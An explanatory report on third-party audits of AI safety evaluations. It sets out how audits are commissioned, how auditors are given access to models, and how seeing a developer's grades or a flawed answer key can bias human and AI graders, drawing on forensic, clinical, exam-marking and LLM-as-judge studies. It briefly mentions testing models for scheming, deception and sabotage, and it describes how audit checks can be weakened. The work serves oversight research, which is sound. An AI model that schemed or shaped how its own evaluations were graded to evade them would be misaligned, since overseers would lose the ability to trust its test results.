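# Independence and Blinding of Third-Party Auditors of AI Safety Evaluations

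## How a third-party safety evaluation is commissioned, run and graded

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. Testers might check whether the model can guide a novice through work with a dangerous pathogen, break into a computer network, or deceive the people who supervise it. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests themselves and use the results to help decide whether to release a model. They also stand to profit from the release. This conflict of interest is one reason to bring in an auditor, an outside organisation that runs further tests or checks the developer's safety claims. In a commissioned audit, the developer chooses the auditor and usually pays it or grants it access.

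*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose 48 authors include staff of several auditors, uses the word "audit" more strictly, for an assessment that covers a developer's systems and practices as a whole and draws on deep access to non-public information. The proposal says that auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though it counts a few recent reviews as early examples of the lowest level of such auditing.

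AI developers and auditors have described their procedures in some detail. Far fewer people have measured how much a developer's influence shifts an AI audit's findings, and much of the evidence comes from forensic science, medicine, pollution control and accounting.

### From appointment to publication

The developer first chooses an auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and concentrated among a few companies, although Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The developer and auditor then negotiate a contract, which can set the scope, the fee, and what the auditor may publish. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, and developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

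The next step is to give the evaluator access to the model, and the kind of access limits every later step. Most outside evaluators can only send the model text and read its replies, as an ordinary user does. This is a poor way to learn what the model could do in the worst case, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, therefore asks for a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the public one, and for the power to switch safeguards off. Until recently, outside testers also often received only the final version, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Developers have since begun to let auditors work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded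 Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months within OpenAI, under access rules that critics of the programme consider too narrow.

With access agreed, the auditor designs its tests or takes over the developer's. The AI Security Institute uses several kinds:

- sets of questions, which software can put to the model and score automatically;
- tasks in which the model operates software tools, for instance to find a string of text hidden on a target computer;
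- red teaming, in which specialists try by hand to draw out harmful help or get past the safeguards;
- studies that compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

The quickest automated tests take a few days and the most thorough work takes several weeks. Because release dates leave little time, the institute writes up its methods, its scoring protocol and the overall form of its results before it begins work on the model. Researchers call this preregistration. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for another reason. If auditors fix the questions and the criteria for success in advance, they cannot change them later to suit early results.

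Someone also has to decide what counts as a good answer. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the institute finds that open questions give a much fuller picture of what a model can do. For open questions, experts in the field write a rubric, which sets out what earns credit and how much. There may also be a reference answer, which graders treat as correct. A set of reference answers is called an answer key. A good rubric lists the essential components of a right answer and any acceptable alternatives. Writing one takes a lot of judgement. The same response, with four components out of six, can pass under one rubric and fail under a stricter one.

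Testers then put the questions to the model and store its responses. Output varies from run to run, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results. To find out what the model can do at its best, testers refine their prompts and may give it extra tools. They refine the prompts on a separate set of tasks, since tuning on the test itself would exaggerate the model's ability.

Human or AI graders compare each stored response with the rubric or reference answer and record a score. The AI Security Institute uses both human experts and AI graders, and it calibrates the AI graders against scores from experts.

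The developer may see a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues support this step, within limits, because a developer can correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditor missed. They want the developer's comments on record so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditor responded. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, first wrote a private report for each company participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. In other cases the findings appear in the system card, a document that the developer publishes about its own model. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, system cards often left out the auditor's methods and sometimes did not name the auditor.

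### Three jobs that share a name

People use "audit" for at least three kinds of work.

One type of third-party evaluation involves running new tests. OpenAI describes this as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to make a claim about a particular capability. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo examined the model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its developers intended), and compared it with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

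An auditor can instead try to confirm the developer's own results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three ways to do this. The auditor can repeat the developer's tests, review whether those tests measure what they are meant to measure, or examine the reasoning that leads from the scores to a conclusion about safety. Repeating a test properly requires a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rubrics. Re-grading stored responses takes fewer resources but verifies less, because the auditor doesn't run the model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a current example of reviewing the tests. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining the scope and quality of the company's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

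Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which precautions. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes compliance reviews, in which an outside party assesses whether a company is following its own framework. The evidence is likely to include release checklists, records of decisions and staff interviews as well as test scores. A company could pass with weak tests if its framework required nothing better.

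One engagement often mixes these jobs, but it matters which one an auditor is doing at a given moment. An auditor running new tests can reach a score before the developer has one, while an auditor confirming the developer's score usually knows that score from the first day.

### Who does the work

METR is the best-known of the non-profits. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access", and METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments.

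Some outside testers are government institutes, chiefly the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed both, under their earlier names, among its outside testers. It said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by the two institutes has found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

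Commercial firms are also involved. Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is one of four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's role is hard to categorise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that this looked a lot like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum calls outside help that extends a developer's own testing "supplementation", and treats it as a separate function from checking the developer's claims.

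### How much an audit takes on trust

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At each higher level, the auditor verifies more for itself instead of taking the company's word.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor works from | What it still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
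| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; selected documents; some interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
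| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; any record or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

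The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to the costs. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As of January 2026, it considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The rules on the auditor's independence also tighten as the levels rise. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest, AAL-2 adds waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer, and AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company. However, the level descriptions contain no rule on whether graders may see the developer's scores before giving their own.

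### One audit and three channels of influence

A hypothetical case shows why that omission matters. A developer tests a new model with 400 free-text questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Under its safety framework, it must add safeguards if the model earns credit on half of the questions. The developer's own graders, using its rubric, give credit to 184 responses, or 46 per cent. The developer reports that the model scored below the threshold and hires an auditor to confirm the result.

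Sixteen more credited responses would bring the model to the threshold, so an auditor who reversed about 7 per cent of the 216 "no credit" grades would overturn the conclusion. An audit that only re-grades the stored responses does not meet even AAL-1, the level at which auditors run their own tests on the model.

The developer can influence this audit without asking for a favourable finding, because it chose the auditor, pays the fee, and will need an auditor again for its next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor may suspect that future work or continued access does.

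It can also act through the grading criteria and the contract terms. Suppose the rubric gives credit only to responses that state every temperature and concentration in a procedure. A response that leaves out one temperature scores nothing, even if it would get a competent reader through most of the procedure. An auditor can apply this rubric without error and arrive at 46 per cent again. The contract might also limit the auditor to the 400 stored responses, so it cannot test whether better prompts would have drawn more from the model.

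The last way the developer can influence the audit is through what the graders see. The developer sends a spreadsheet with the model's response in one column and the developer's grade in the next. When a grader reaches a borderline response, she has already read "no credit" beside it, and she may defer to that grade instead of judging the response herself. If many graders do the same, the audit will report close agreement with the developer, but that agreement will be very weak evidence that the developer's grades are right.

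### Why independence and blinding are different safeguards

Independence and blinding are separate, and an audit can have either one without the other. Independence is the auditor's freedom from financial, personal and contractual ties that could influence its findings. Anthropic, for instance, says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Blinding means withholding from a grader any information that could sway the grade, such as the developer's score or the identity of the model.

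A grader on a government salary, with no shares in any AI company and no hope of a job at one, has one less motive to agree with the developer than a paid consultant does. But if she opens the spreadsheet with the developer's grades in it, she still sees "no credit" before she judges the response, just as the consultant would.

Hiding the developer's grades, shuffling the responses and concealing which model wrote them allows a grader to judge independently. However, the grader still applies the developer's rubric, so a response that omits a required temperature still scores zero. Blinding the grader also doesn't remove the incentive created by the auditor's fee. After the grading, the auditor decides how hard to press disagreements between the grader's grades and the developer's, and it may want the next contract.

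## What human graders do when they can see the answer or an earlier grade

To measure how much the "no credit" in the developer's spreadsheet sways graders in the pathogen audit, researchers would have to show the developer's grades to some graders and hide them from the rest. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a commissioned AI audit. Similar experiments have tested fingerprint examiners, clinical-trial assessors, exam markers and people who label text, but their results apply to AI audits only by inference, which is safer in some cases than in others.

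### Why a visible grade changes a judgement

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first value they see. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. A grader who would have given a response four points out of six may settle on three if the sheet already shows an earlier grade of two.

Confirmation bias leads people to look for, notice and trust evidence that fits what they already believe, and to discount the rest. A grader who has read an earlier grade of "no credit" looks for an omission, such as a missing temperature, and finds one. If she had read "credit", she might have used that time to check the steps the response got right.

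Agreeing can also take less work than disagreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this by having 2,784 people recruited online check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. Each table had a right answer, so the accepted errors were not differences of opinion.

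An audit can easily create the same imbalance. If a grader has to write a justification whenever she overturns the developer's grade, but not when she keeps it, keeping it takes less work.

Graders can also have a good reason to change a judgement after seeing an earlier grade. Suppose the developer's grader gave a response no credit because step five of the procedure would ruin the sample. The auditor's grader missed this, but when she sees the grade, she rereads the response, spots the problem and corrects her mistake. Deference would be repeating the grade without having reached it by her own judgement. The recorded grade is the same in both cases, so most of the experiments leave room for argument about which one happened.

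### Experts who know which result to expect

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) is the best-known experiment on expert judgement. It tested only five fingerprint examiners, who had an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners agreed that the researchers could test them at some point in the following year without telling them when. For each examiner, the researchers found in the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real criminal investigation in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

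A colleague gave each examiner the old pair and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The examiners had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and they had instructions to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three of the five now declared a definite non-match. A fourth said the prints held too little information for a decision, and the fifth repeated the original verdict.

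Five people is a very small sample, and the researchers had no comparison group that saw its old prints again without the story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) point to later research showing that examiners sometimes reach different conclusions about the same prints even without such a cue. Ordinary inconsistency might explain one of the changes, though three outright reversals out of five would be a lot. The cue was also unusually strong, because the examiners were told that a match on these prints was a notorious mistake. A developer's "no credit" is a milder hint. Still, the examiners had been told to disregard the cue, and an auditor that shows its graders the developer's grades can do little more than give them the same instruction.

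Clinical trials provide much more data. In some trials, one assessor knows which treatment each patient received and another assesses the same patients without knowing. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers calculated two odds ratios, one from each assessor's judgements. An odds ratio here is the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds of failure in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the new treatment. They then divided the unblinded ratio by the blinded one:

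OR(unblinded) ÷ OR(blinded) = 0.64 on average (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96)

If a blinded assessor's results gave an odds ratio of 0.80, an unblinded assessor's would typically give about 0.51. The researchers call this a 36 per cent exaggeration.

In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two assessors agreed on a median of 78 per cent of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3 per cent of the patients in each trial would have removed the difference between the two results. An audit can therefore report high agreement between graders even when a few biased grades have changed its result. In the pathogen audit, 3 per cent of the 400 responses is 12, and the model needs only 16 more credited responses to reach the threshold.

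In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), the same team looked at outcomes that assessors score on a scale, such as the severity of angina or of facial wrinkles. Across 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68 per cent. The confidence interval is wide, from 14 to 230 per cent.

Other studies have found much less exaggeration. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four studies that had compared trials with blinded assessors to different trials without them, and found a ratio of 1.01, which means practically no effect. It does report exaggeration for subjective outcomes, but all three of its figures come from reviews by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, so they are not independent support. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*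 examined side effects in 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 overall and 1.01 for subjective outcomes.

These null results deserve some weight, but they come from comparisons between different trials. Trials that blind their assessors may also differ from other trials in their patients, their size and how carefully they were run, and any of these differences could hide an effect or imitate one. Most of those differences disappear when a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients in the same trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reports moderate certainty in the comparisons made within trials, which suggest that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits, and low certainty in the comparisons between trials. The result for side effects might also mean that assessors who hope a drug works have no preference about what they find on its harms, though nobody has shown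 this.

As one would expect, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found more bias where assessors had to use more judgement, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective yes-or-no outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones.

The unblinded assessors in these trials knew the treatment but not anyone else's verdict, because Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which assessors could see each other's results. The trials are therefore evidence about how expectations affect assessments, but provide little direct evidence about whether graders copy earlier grades. A grader in an AI audit has similar expectations if she knows which model wrote a response or that the developer has already declared the model safe.

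### Second markers who see the first mark

Exam boards sometimes have a second examiner mark a script (a candidate's written paper) that a colleague has already marked. This is much closer to an auditor re-grading a developer's stored responses. Vidal Rodeiro, in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007), used 200 scripts from a Classical Greek exam and 200 from an English exam, both for 16-year-olds in England. Senior examiners re-marked each script twice, once as a clean copy and once with the first examiner's marks and comments on it. No examiner saw the same script in both forms. Where two marks differed by more than a tenth of the total available, a principal examiner decided the final mark.

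| Exam | What the second marker saw | Gave exactly the first mark | Average gap between marks | Went to the principal examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek (60 marks) | Clean script | 17% | 2.0 | 2.5% |
| Greek (60 marks) | First marks and comments | 50% | 0.7 | 0% |
| English (40 marks) | Clean script | 3% | 5.6 | 51.5% |
| English (40 marks) | First marks and comments | 36% | 1.8 | 11.5% |

English examiners have more room for interpretation than Greek examiners, and their blind marks differed much more. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the second markers could see the first mark. The second markers got through five or six scripts an hour either way, so they were probably not just copying the earlier marks.

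Vidal Rodeiro suggests two explanations. Second markers may be unable to ignore the first mark, even if they try hard to. Or they may see from the comments why a colleague gave that mark and willingly agree, because they have learned of something they would have missed alone. The comments could also mislead them, since a second marker is less likely to notice a point that the first marker overlooked.

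In *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, reviewed earlier research, including a similar result from 1979. The average gap between the first and second marks was 2.74 when the first marks were visible and 5.51 when they were not. Two further studies in the review looked at senior examiners monitoring junior ones. When the senior examiners could see the junior examiners' marks, the monitoring overestimated the junior examiners' accuracy. An auditor that can see the grades while checking a developer's graders is doing much the same job.

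Ofqual then ran its own experiment and found that hiding the first mark did not always make re-marking more accurate. Thirty-two senior examiners re-marked scripts from three exams under several procedures. The researchers estimated each script's "true score" by averaging the marks of all the examiners who had marked it blind. The most accurate procedure was to have two examiners mark a script blind and then agree on a final mark. This put 86 per cent of marks within two marks of the true score, compared with 74 per cent of the original marks. The second most accurate was the ordinary review, in which the examiner could see the original marks and was supposed to change them only if they were unjustifiable. A single blind re-mark was less accurate than the ordinary review.

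This result is more striking because Ofqual estimated the true score from an average that included each blind re-mark, which should have given blind re-marking a slight advantage. Ofqual suggests that a lone examiner who starts afresh can misread or overlook part of an answer, and has no earlier marking to help catch the mistake. According to Ofqual, Fearnley found in 2005 that using two blind markers also had only a modest benefit, bringing marks closer to the definitive marks by less than one mark on average.

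### Why following a colleague can help and following a developer can hurt

A sighted second marker can do better than a blind one even if she is partly deferring, because two noisy marks contain more information than one. Let *T* be the mark that a script deserves. The first marker gives *D* = *T* + *b* + *e*₁, where *b* is a consistent lean towards higher or lower marks and *e*₁ is random error. A second marker working blind gives *A* = *T* + *e*₂. Assume that the two random errors are independent and have the same variance, σ². A second marker who can see *D* ends up somewhere between the two:

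*R* = *wD* + (1 − *w*)*A*

The weight *w* is 0 for a marker who ignores the first mark and 1 for one who copies it. *R* has bias *wb* and variance (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)σ². At *w* = ½, *R* has half the variance of a blind mark, but also has half of the first marker's bias.

That trade-off is often worth making in a school exam. The first examiner may be a little harsh or lenient but gains nothing if a particular candidate fails, so *b* should usually be small. A developer does gain if its model stays below a danger threshold, so its bias may be large and will probably favor that result. Averaging does not remove a bias that an auditor's graders have absorbed. This is the main reason to doubt that Ofqual's result for sighted review would hold in a commissioned audit.

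The same algebra shows why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. The gap between *R* and *D* is (1 − *w*) times the gap between *A* and *D*, so it shrinks as *w* rises, whether the first mark was right or badly wrong. In Vidal Rodeiro's data, the average gap in both subjects was about a third as large when the first marks were visible as when they were hidden, which would put *w* at roughly two-thirds. This estimate is rough because *w* doesn't separate deference to the first mark from persuasion by the comments.

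### Labels that an AI has suggested

Developers increasingly have an AI system grade first and ask people to check its work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this arrangement affects human labels with 410 online workers. In the main part of the experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, and chose from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

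Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40 per cent of the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had chosen. Those who saw GPT-4's labels first chose 81 to 87 per cent of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. Unanimous support for GPT-4's labels was 8 per cent without suggestions and rose most, to 38 per cent, when the software had already highlighted the suggested labels on the form.

The researchers then used the workers' labels as an answer key and scored GPT-4 against it using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the key from unaided workers and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the key came from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

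The workers who saw suggestions were not obviously careless. They took no less time than the others, failed comprehension checks about as often, and felt more confident. An auditor who interviewed them afterwards would have had little reason for concern.

The experiment cannot show whether workers deferred to the labels they were shown or used them to correct their own mistakes, because the excerpts had no agreed right labels. With 20 labels to consider, an unaided worker may have forgotten one that plainly applied. The participants were also online workers rather than specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues think that experts might be less easily swayed. The finding is most relevant to AI evaluations that require similar interpretation, such as judging whether a model's reply was deceptive, and less relevant to tests with a single correct string of text.

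Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, came closer to isolating deference, because they chose when the AI would be wrong. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read testimony pointing towards guilt or innocence in each of three criminal cases. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third incorrectly. Half of the participants saw its assessment before giving their own judgement, and the others judged first. In both this experiment and a second, the wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging.

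Other experiments have found less deference. In one that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68 per cent. Few changed their answers. Judging first may have made them less likely to defer, as may knowing that the program was often wrong. In a study of drug prescribing, by contrast, errors rose by 56.9 per cent when software wrongly indicated that a drug did not suit the patient.

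In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz and colleagues use the term "Rubber-Stamp Effect" for people blindly trusting an AI's labels and no longer checking them. In a later essay, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz cites Agudo and colleagues as having shown that people who see the system's assessment first usually agree with it blindly. Agudo and colleagues' own summary is more cautious. It reports lower accuracy, which is possible even if most participants resisted the error.

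Dietz also argues that people are bad at giving a long response a single score against a complex rubric. Without help, they overlook things and interpret the rubric differently, so their grades vary a great deal. This fits what Ofqual found with single blind re-marks. An auditor that only hides the developer's grades may replace biased grades with inconsistent ones.

### An AI test that recorded both judgements

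GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions published by Rein and colleagues in 2023, is one of the few AI tests whose makers reported expert accuracy both before and after the experts saw the official answers. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered each question, then saw the official answer and the question writer's explanation. Their initial answers matched the official ones 65 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 74 per cent when the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts had identified in retrospect.

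The nine-point difference may come from experts correcting their own mistakes. The questions were difficult enough that a competent chemist could drop a sign or misremember a reaction, and an explanation would show her where she had gone wrong. If so, 74 per cent is the better estimate of how often the official answers are sound.

But the experts had just got the problem wrong and were looking at a confident explanation labelled as the correct answer. Some of them may have found it easier to concede a mistake than to argue. To know how many, the researchers would have needed to plant some wrong official answers, with equally plausible explanations, and count how often experts "admitted" to errors they had not made. Without that check, we don't know how much of the 74 per cent figure reflects deference.

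The 65 per cent figure does not have this problem, because the experts answered before they saw the key. Readers who distrust the later figure can use this one. If the experts had seen the key from the start, the researchers could have reported only one figure, and nobody could have told how much the key had affected it.

### How often the official answer is wrong

Graders who defer to a visible answer do little harm when that answer is right, but official answers in AI evaluations are wrong more often than one might expect, even in tests that experts wrote and reviewed.

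In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released an update to FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. FrontierMath was among the most respected tests in the field, and leading developers had been reporting scores on it.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software. It grades each proposed fix by running test cases instead of comparing it with a written reference answer. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But the 138 problems made up 27.6 per cent of the set, so at least 16 per cent of all the problems were defective, even if the rest had no flaws.

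Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of questions written by specialists in many subjects. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers had experts check questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18 per cent. According to FutureHouse, the original reviewers did not have to fully verify a question's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Like Beck and colleagues' participants, those reviewers could see an answer and had little reason to do the extra work of proving it wrong.

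Outsiders can examine these public tests, but they have no comparable figures for developers' private safety tests, whose answer keys may be better or worse. A wrong reference answer usually makes a model lose credit for a correct response. On a test of mathematics or programming, this makes the developer's product look worse, so the developer has a motive to find the mistake. On a test of dangerous knowledge, it makes the model look safer, so the developer may have less motive to find it.

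Suppose that 40 of the developer's 400 grades in the pathogen audit are wrong. The developer denied credit to 30 responses that deserved it and gave credit to 10 that did not. The true score is then 204 out of 400, or 51 per cent, and the model has crossed the threshold. Graders who caught every error would find this. Graders who deferred to half of the wrong grades of each kind would credit 194 responses, or 48.5 per cent. The auditor would then report 95 per cent agreement with the developer and confirm the developer's finding that the model was below the threshold.

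## What AI graders do when given a reference answer, a rubric or an earlier score

An auditor can also have an AI model do the re-grading, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). An AI grader has no career at stake and can grade 400 responses several times in an afternoon, but its verdicts still depend on what the auditor shows it. Experiments on AI graders resemble an AI audit more closely than studies of fingerprinting or exam marking do, because they use AI models to grade AI-written responses. But none of them took place in a commissioned audit, and most used questions about science, finance or general knowledge rather than dangerous capabilities.

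### What the grader receives

The grading model works only from what it learned in training and the prompt the auditor sends it. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) used a typical prompt, which contains instructions, a reference answer worth full marks, a rubric describing what earns each score from 1 to 5, the question, and the response to be graded, in that order. The grader writes feedback and then a whole-number score. With other prompts, the grader only labels a response "correct" or "incorrect", or picks the better of two responses.

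Some tests use several graders. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public-law exams, uses three models from different developers. Each receives the case, its reference solution and the essay, and the essay's score is the median of their three scores. The test's makers also have the models grade control answers: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. This last answer should get low marks because it contains no legal reasoning.

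A model normally starts each grading call with no memory of the previous one, so an auditor can hide the developer's grade by leaving it out of the prompt. The auditor can also include the grade by accident, for example if its software pastes entire rows of the developer's spreadsheet, including the grade column, into the prompt.

Reference answers are harder to leave out, because an auditor that reuses the developer's grading prompt also gets the developer's key and rubric. Suppose the pathogen test had 400 questions, the reference answers to 20 of them were wrong, and the tested model answered 16 of those 20 correctly. A grader that follows the key denies credit for all 16. The auditor runs the same prompt and confirms the developer's 46 per cent, although a correct key would have credited 200 responses instead of 184 and put the model at the threshold. Using a different grading model wouldn't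 help if it also followed the key.

### A correct key, a wrong key and no key

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the reference answer matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, MT-Bench, whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of those 40 answers were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning, so the researchers corrected them. Six models then answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and the researchers dropped the 14 per cent that got no clear verdict.

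Five AI models graded the rest. The researchers measured agreement with the human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree on every response. Two graders who each gave credit to a random 46 per cent of responses would agree about half the time, and their kappa would be zero.

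The results depended heavily on whether the grader could have answered the question itself. These are the kappas for three of the graders when they judged one response at a time:

| Grader | Answered the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
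| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's unaided grades were little better than chance on questions it had got wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, graded better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o did without one.

Krumdick and colleagues then tried other references on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa across the five graders was 0.69 with the human-written reference and 0.46 with none. It was 0.50 with a reference taken from a different question, so irrelevant text did no measurable harm. It fell to 0.21 with a reference edited to look right but reach the wrong answer. The graders' mistakes with these edited references were mostly rejections of correct responses, though in a few cases a grader detected that the reference was wrong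 and did not follow it. Kappa was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and people had verified, which suggests that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it.

The study's design probably makes the human-written references look better than they are. The human graders saw the same references as the AI graders, so an unnoticed mistake in a reference could lead both to make the same error, which would count as agreement. This problem doesn't affect the poor result for wrong references, because the human graders had seen the correct ones.

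### When the key contradicts what the grader knows

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 graders on four sets of factual questions after replacing correct answers in the answer keys with wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers were absurd, such as Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible mistakes that GPT-5 had written. Each grader saw one response that matched the false key and one that gave the true answer. A grader that followed the key would credit the first and reject the second.

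The table gives results for SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Grader | Absurd key: credited the matching response | Absurd key: rejected the true answer | Plausible wrong key: credited the matching response | Plausible wrong key: rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% | 60.5% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% | 94.1% | 63.5% |
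| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 23.1% | 97.3% | 40.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that graders often disregard the answer key and rely on what they learned in training. This fits Qwen 2.5 72B well, which credited most true answers whatever the key said. It fits GPT-4o less well, because when the key was absurd, GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, including most responses that matched the key and most that were true. GPT-5 followed the key almost every time.

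Lee and colleagues define the grader's job as applying the answer key, so they count overriding the key as a failure. An auditor that suspects the developer's key is wrong might want the grader to override it. In the pathogen example, a grader that behaved like GPT-5 would deny credit to nearly all of the 16 correct responses, while one that behaved like Qwen 2.5 72B might give credit to more than half of them. Two auditors using the same prompt and responses but different graders could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the threshold.

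Graders overrode the key less often when it concerned facts that change quickly or when the planted name was obscure. Lee and colleagues think models have weaker beliefs in these cases and are more likely to accept the key. If so, an AI grader is more likely to follow a wrong key on specialised laboratory work than on school science, but none of these studies tested that.

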